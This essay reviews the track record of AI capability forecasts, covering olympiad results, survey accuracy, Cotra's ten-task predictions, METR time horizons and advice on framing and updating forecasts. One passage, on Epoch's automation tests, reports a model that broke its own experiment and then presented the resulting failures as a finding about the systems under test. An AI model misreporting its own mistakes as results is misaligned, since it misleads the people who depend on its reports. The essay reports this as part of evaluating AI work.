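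## What the record implies for forecasting other AI abilities

The olympiad forecasts from 2021 and 2022 were mostly too cautious, but AI Digest's survey is a reason not to expect every other AI ability to arrive early too. Its median forecasts for 2025 were almost exact for FrontierMath, too low for Cybench and too high for SWE-bench Verified. Raising all three to allow for surprises would have made the FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified forecasts worse.

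### Why the one-year forecasts did better

Part of the reason is that the same uncertainty about a growth rate produces a wider range of outcomes over a longer period. Suppose a forecaster believes that the length of task AI can handle doubles every three to seven months. That implies growth of between 3.3-fold and 16-fold over one year, and between 35-fold and about 4,100-fold over three years. The ends of the range are about five times apart after one year and more than a hundred times apart after three.

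A short forecasting horizon isn't enough to make a forecast accurate, though. Hypermind's forecasters greatly underestimated scores on the MATH benchmark only ten months ahead, when hardly anyone had tried language models on it. AI Digest's respondents knew much more about their tests. Reasoning models already existed, several companies were competing on the same benchmarks, and the main uncertainty was how much a known method would raise scores in twelve months.

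Long experience doesn't seem to have been the reason, since Epoch AI reports that 80% of the respondents who had worked on or studied AI had done so for five years or less.

Even these forecasters had trouble with a sudden jump. OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% while the survey was open. The median of the forecasts made before the jump was about 30% too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% too high. The Epoch AI researcher who reviewed the survey had overestimated by more. In May 2025 this researcher expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. But those levels describe difficulty for people, and they turned out to be a poor guide to which problems AI could solve. Christiano had made a similar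 mistake about the IMO, which led him to underestimate AI.

Percentage scores also have a ceiling, so a forecast of 88% can't be more than 12 points too low. Revenue has no ceiling, and respondents expected only about half of the $30.4 billion a year that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together reached. Some of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on a number for OpenAI from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Even from that higher start, revenue grew about 4.8-fold, whereas the high end of what respondents expected was a tripling, which would have brought it to $19.2 billion.

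AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, which it did. Many had argued that models wouldn't invent new kinds of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that. But a model could also meet OpenAI's definition of high risk by substantially helping people with only basic training, and these forecasters were wrong about that part.

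### Ten tasks, from Pokémon to a wedding

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, came third in AI Digest's survey. In January 2026 she chose five fields and named two tasks in each. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for the harder one. She scored all ten predictions on 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

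| Field | Task with an 80% chance | Status in August | Task with a 20% chance | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon, or a game about as hard, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a strategy card game | Not yet |
| Planning | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
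| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as a named classic | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

On the IMO she did better than the market. Her 80% forecast had a log loss of 0.3 bits, compared with 0.7 for Manifold's 62% on a perfect score. A perfect score was slightly harder, since it also required the other five problems, but in practice the sixth was the main doubt. Across the ten tasks, she judged AI to be reaching milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, while planning and video were roughly on schedule.

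Organising the wedding is hard for reasons that have little to do with what people usually think of as intelligence. Many adults with no special training can organise one, though almost none of them could solve an IMO problem 3. Cotra thought poor reliability and judgment would hold AI agents back. Small lapses add up over a long project. If it has 200 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes them all without a mistake only 13% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 82%. This calculation is a bit harsh, because an agent can notice and fix some mistakes, such as a double-booked photographer, but others are expensive by the time anyone notices.

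Training a model to plan weddings is also harder. A model can attempt an olympiad problem thousands of times in a day and get a mark for each attempt. Planning a wedding takes months, real caterers won't answer thousands of practice enquiries, and there is no agreed way to mark the result.

When forecasting AI progress on a task, it helps to ask whether developers can easily check the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for faster progress on several measures and found it on three. Those three mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a program can often check the answer, and Epoch AI warned that the speed-up might not extend to other work.

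But this distinction can also mislead, because tasks can move from one side of it to the other. In spring 2025, olympiad proofs looked like a task that language models couldn't easily practise, since no program could mark a proof in ordinary language. That was partly why Greg Burnham gave a language model a 5% chance of solving a hard problem. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold level that summer anyway, and DeepSeek later showed that a model could learn to do the marking. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how soon somebody will find a way to grade the task, and how much each attempt costs. Grading proofs took a clever idea, while grading a model's work on weddings would require many real weddings or a very good simulation of one.

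Forecasts about open-ended tasks are also harder to score than forecasts about olympiads, where nobody needed to debate a result of 42 out of 42. Cotra had two AI models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, help her with the scoring. Fable's assessment was that AI had probably already organised a birthday party somewhere without anybody documenting it, and Sol's was that it probably hadn't. Cotra leaned towards Sol's assessment but marked the task as unclear, because an AI agent might manage a party if someone spent more money and effort on the set-up than a child's party is worth.

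Cotra pointed out that she had chosen her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. The same is true of contests and benchmarks. People can score forecasts about them, so those forecasts make up most of the record of AI forecasting. Anyone who applies that record to other kinds of tasks will expect AI to improve faster than it does.

### Research mathematics

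Research is the natural next step after the olympiad. In July 2025, Junehyuk Jung expected AI to help with unsolved problems within a year. He believed that models able to solve hard problems in ordinary language would make "collaboration between AI and mathematicians" possible, according to the South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI's AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*.

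A respectable argument on the other side was that olympiad contestants start out knowing that somebody has already solved every problem, and that the solution needs only school-level methods and an hour or two of work. Researchers working on an open problem don't know whether a proof exists, whether known methods are enough, or even whether the statement is true. Kevin Buzzard had made a similar point from his own experience.

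Jung was right about the timing. By mid-August 2026, according to Cotra's count in Planned Obsolescence, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions within a couple of months, and formal proof checkers had verified them. OpenAI's launch page for a later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model had helped solve long-open mathematical problems and scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Cotra's count came thirteen months after the first gold-level scores, so whatever the difference between contest problems and open ones, it didn't hold AI back for long.

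Almost everyone who gave a numerical forecast for this expected slower progress than occurred. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for a top journal. Cotra, who expected fast progress, gave only a 20% chance that AI would write a paper of that standard during 2026.

Her own verdict on that forecast shows what remains of the counterargument. She first announced that AI had passed the test. Several people replied that AI agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper, and she changed the verdict to ambiguous, though she thought AI had passed "in spirit". She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics when she wrote "paper" in the forecast. Her 20% forecast gets a penalty of 2.3 bits if the task counts as done and 0.3 bits if it doesn't.

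Research includes choosing a question, finding an argument, checking it and explaining why it matters. AI became good at finding arguments first, and computers could help with the checking. Choosing and explaining seem harder to check automatically. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes tests in which AI agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote it up. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The papers were about AI and not mathematics, but they illustrate the difficulty because researchers can't use a proof checker to decide whether an experiment was worth running.

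Some forecasters were instead too optimistic, even about proving theorems. *2025 in AI predictions* records that the programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company, HOC, would have an AI as good as he was at proving theorems in a proof assistant by the end of 2025. It didn't, even though most of the arguments for optimism applied, since the task had checkable answers and his company was working on it.

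### Different speeds for different work

By November 2026 there was better evidence on how uneven AI progress was. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, provided the answers could be checked.

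METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the proposed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI tested models on the work its own employees do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which the two best models met 65% of the criteria that an employee would have to meet. They were better at coding and data analysis than at anything that needed taste. In a pilot experiment, one model set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the systems it was testing, a mistake that would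 have required an employee to start again.

None of six models met the standard the next month, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, but Fable scored 17 points higher on the office work. Someone forecasting the two models' usefulness from their benchmark scores would have expected a tie.

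The average also leaves out some progress. Epoch AI had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If evaluators remove each task once AI masters it, the average for the remaining tasks can stay well below 100% for years while AI takes over more of the job.

Kapoor and colleagues describe "a growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. There is clearly a gap, but a batch of rejected papers from one round of tests can't show whether it is growing. That would require measuring both kinds of work repeatedly.

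Some forecasters convert a model's benchmark scores into an estimated time horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside the companies. For the same models at 80% success, Naam found that the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied, which is evidence that the gap was widening.

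But the factor of 33 probably exaggerates the gap. Naam considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of the requests in an office can't be completed by anyone, because the data don't exist or the idea was bad, then a model must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Benchmark designers remove most such tasks. METR also reported improvement on its hard-to-score tasks, so AI is getting better at open-ended work too, though apparently from a lower starting point and at a rate that nobody has measured well.

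### Accuracy now and risk later

Many people followed the IMO forecasts because they wanted to know whom to trust about larger dangers. Christiano had said in advance how far an AI gold would move his views on transformative AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offered a more systematic test because its participants had forecast both near-term events and the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

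The Forecasting Research Institute divided forecasters into four groups by their accuracy on settled questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This doesn't prove that there is no link, because the tournament's groups of participants were nearly equal in accuracy, which makes a correlation hard to find, and only some of the settled questions were about AI. But there is reason to expect a weak link at best. Someone who predicted the IMO result well has shown some understanding of how fast AI improves, but even someone who understood that perfectly could be wrong about whether very capable AI would be dangerous or whether governments would respond in time.

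A question that resolves in 2030 may be more revealing. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts will be 3.2 bits ahead if he does, and the superforecasters will be 0.12 bits ahead if he doesn't. As with Christiano's bet, we would learn very little from the more likely result.

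### Wording a question about an open-ended task

A question about a contest can borrow the contest's rules. A question about organising a wedding has to supply its own. "Will AI be able to plan a wedding by the end of 2027?" would start an argument like the one about the birthday party. Something like this would be easier to settle:

> By 31 December 2027, will an AI system have organised a wedding for at least 100 guests for less than a human planner would charge, with people only approving payments and signing contracts, and will the couple have told a named journalist that they would use it again?

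A question about one wedding is imperfect because the couple may be easily pleased or the wedding might go well by luck. Asking how many of ten such weddings would succeed is better, if someone will pay for them.

The limit on cost is easy to forget. In her original forecasts on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra assumed that the AI's computing could cost about as much as paying a person to do the same task. This is a sensible default because it excludes results that depend on very high spending, without requiring AI to be cheaper than a person.

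The question should also name only one achievement. Proving a new theorem that a top journal would want and writing the paper need separate questions, as do inventing a new threat and helping a novice with an old one. The question also shouldn't depend on a category that a company controls. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so nobody could score the forecasts.

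### Where to start and how wide to go

The best starting point for a forecast is usually a recent score on the task itself and the date it was measured. Some of AI Digest's respondents reasoned from a SWE-bench Verified score of 55% when o3 had already reached 71.7%. A low score is weak evidence that a task is hard if only one or two groups have tried it, as with MATH in 2021. Reading examples for an hour also helps, as Christiano and Barnett discovered.

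Extrapolating from several scores over time makes sense, but equal steps on a chart may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 of METR's tasks. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for AI, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens the claim that time horizons predicted the IMO gold, because that calculation treated each doubling of a model's time horizon from 20 minutes to 160 as equally hard.

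A forecast should also start from AI's current ability at the kind of work being forecast. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 164 on its software index. In January the top overall score was 154 and rising by 15.5 points a year, so the six-point gap equals nearly five months of progress. Both fields have checkable answers, so the gap between either of them and event planning must be much larger.

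AI Digest let its respondents give 80% intervals, which are ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Epoch AI counted how many of those intervals contained it.

| Quantity | Intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Public concern about technology | 73.0% |
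| AI companies' revenue | 57.7% |

Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the intervals contained the result, which is almost exactly the share that should have. Five results are a small sample, however many people forecast them. But people who follow AI seem able to judge their uncertainty about next year's score on an established test, and they don't need to double their ranges out of modesty.

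Forecasters should use wider ranges for money and other quantities without a ceiling, and express them as multiples. The revenue forecast was off by a factor of 1.9 after one year. For December 2026, Cotra gave a median of $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. That range spans a factor of five and is meant to contain the result only 60% of the time.

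For a date several years away, the range should be wider still, and lopsided. Forecasters should put some probability on the next few months, because a company may already have the ability and not have announced it, and some well beyond the median, in case the task is unlike an olympiad and takes AI much longer.

### When to update

Metaculus forecasters moved their IMO dates earlier every year, but not far enough. By her own account, Cotra made the same mistake in 2026. In January she forecast that the longest time horizon METR had reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours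 by December.

METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 35 hours at the end of the year, well within the range Cotra gave in January, so her first forecast looks better than her correction. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because METR had changed to harder tasks in between, and Cotra had doubted that METR would be able to measure such long horizons at all.

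She noted that the February estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An estimate that imprecise is about as likely if the old trend is continuing as if progress has sped up a little, so it should change a forecast only slightly. She also had other evidence, such as AI agents that wrote a working compiler, but those projects were very well specified, and she thought the horizon for such projects was already longer.

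Forecasters can avoid overreacting more easily if they decide beforehand what would count as a surprise. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. That didn't happen. Progress was only somewhat faster than before, with the doubling time falling from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135. This was a useful update even though AI had just reached gold level at the IMO, and someone who counted only that month's headlines would have updated in the opposite direction.

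Finally, a surprise about one ability should move forecasts of similar abilities most. If an AI solves the hardest olympiad problem earlier than expected, that is good evidence about proofs, fair evidence about programming, and poor evidence about practical tasks such as dealing with caterers. Cotra reasoned this way about her most extreme forecasts. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI could take over nearly all of AI research by the end of 2026. By August most of her fields were ahead of schedule, but she did not think she should "mechanically increase" that probability. One reason she gave was that easily specified tasks, like the ten she had chosen, tend to be easier for AI.
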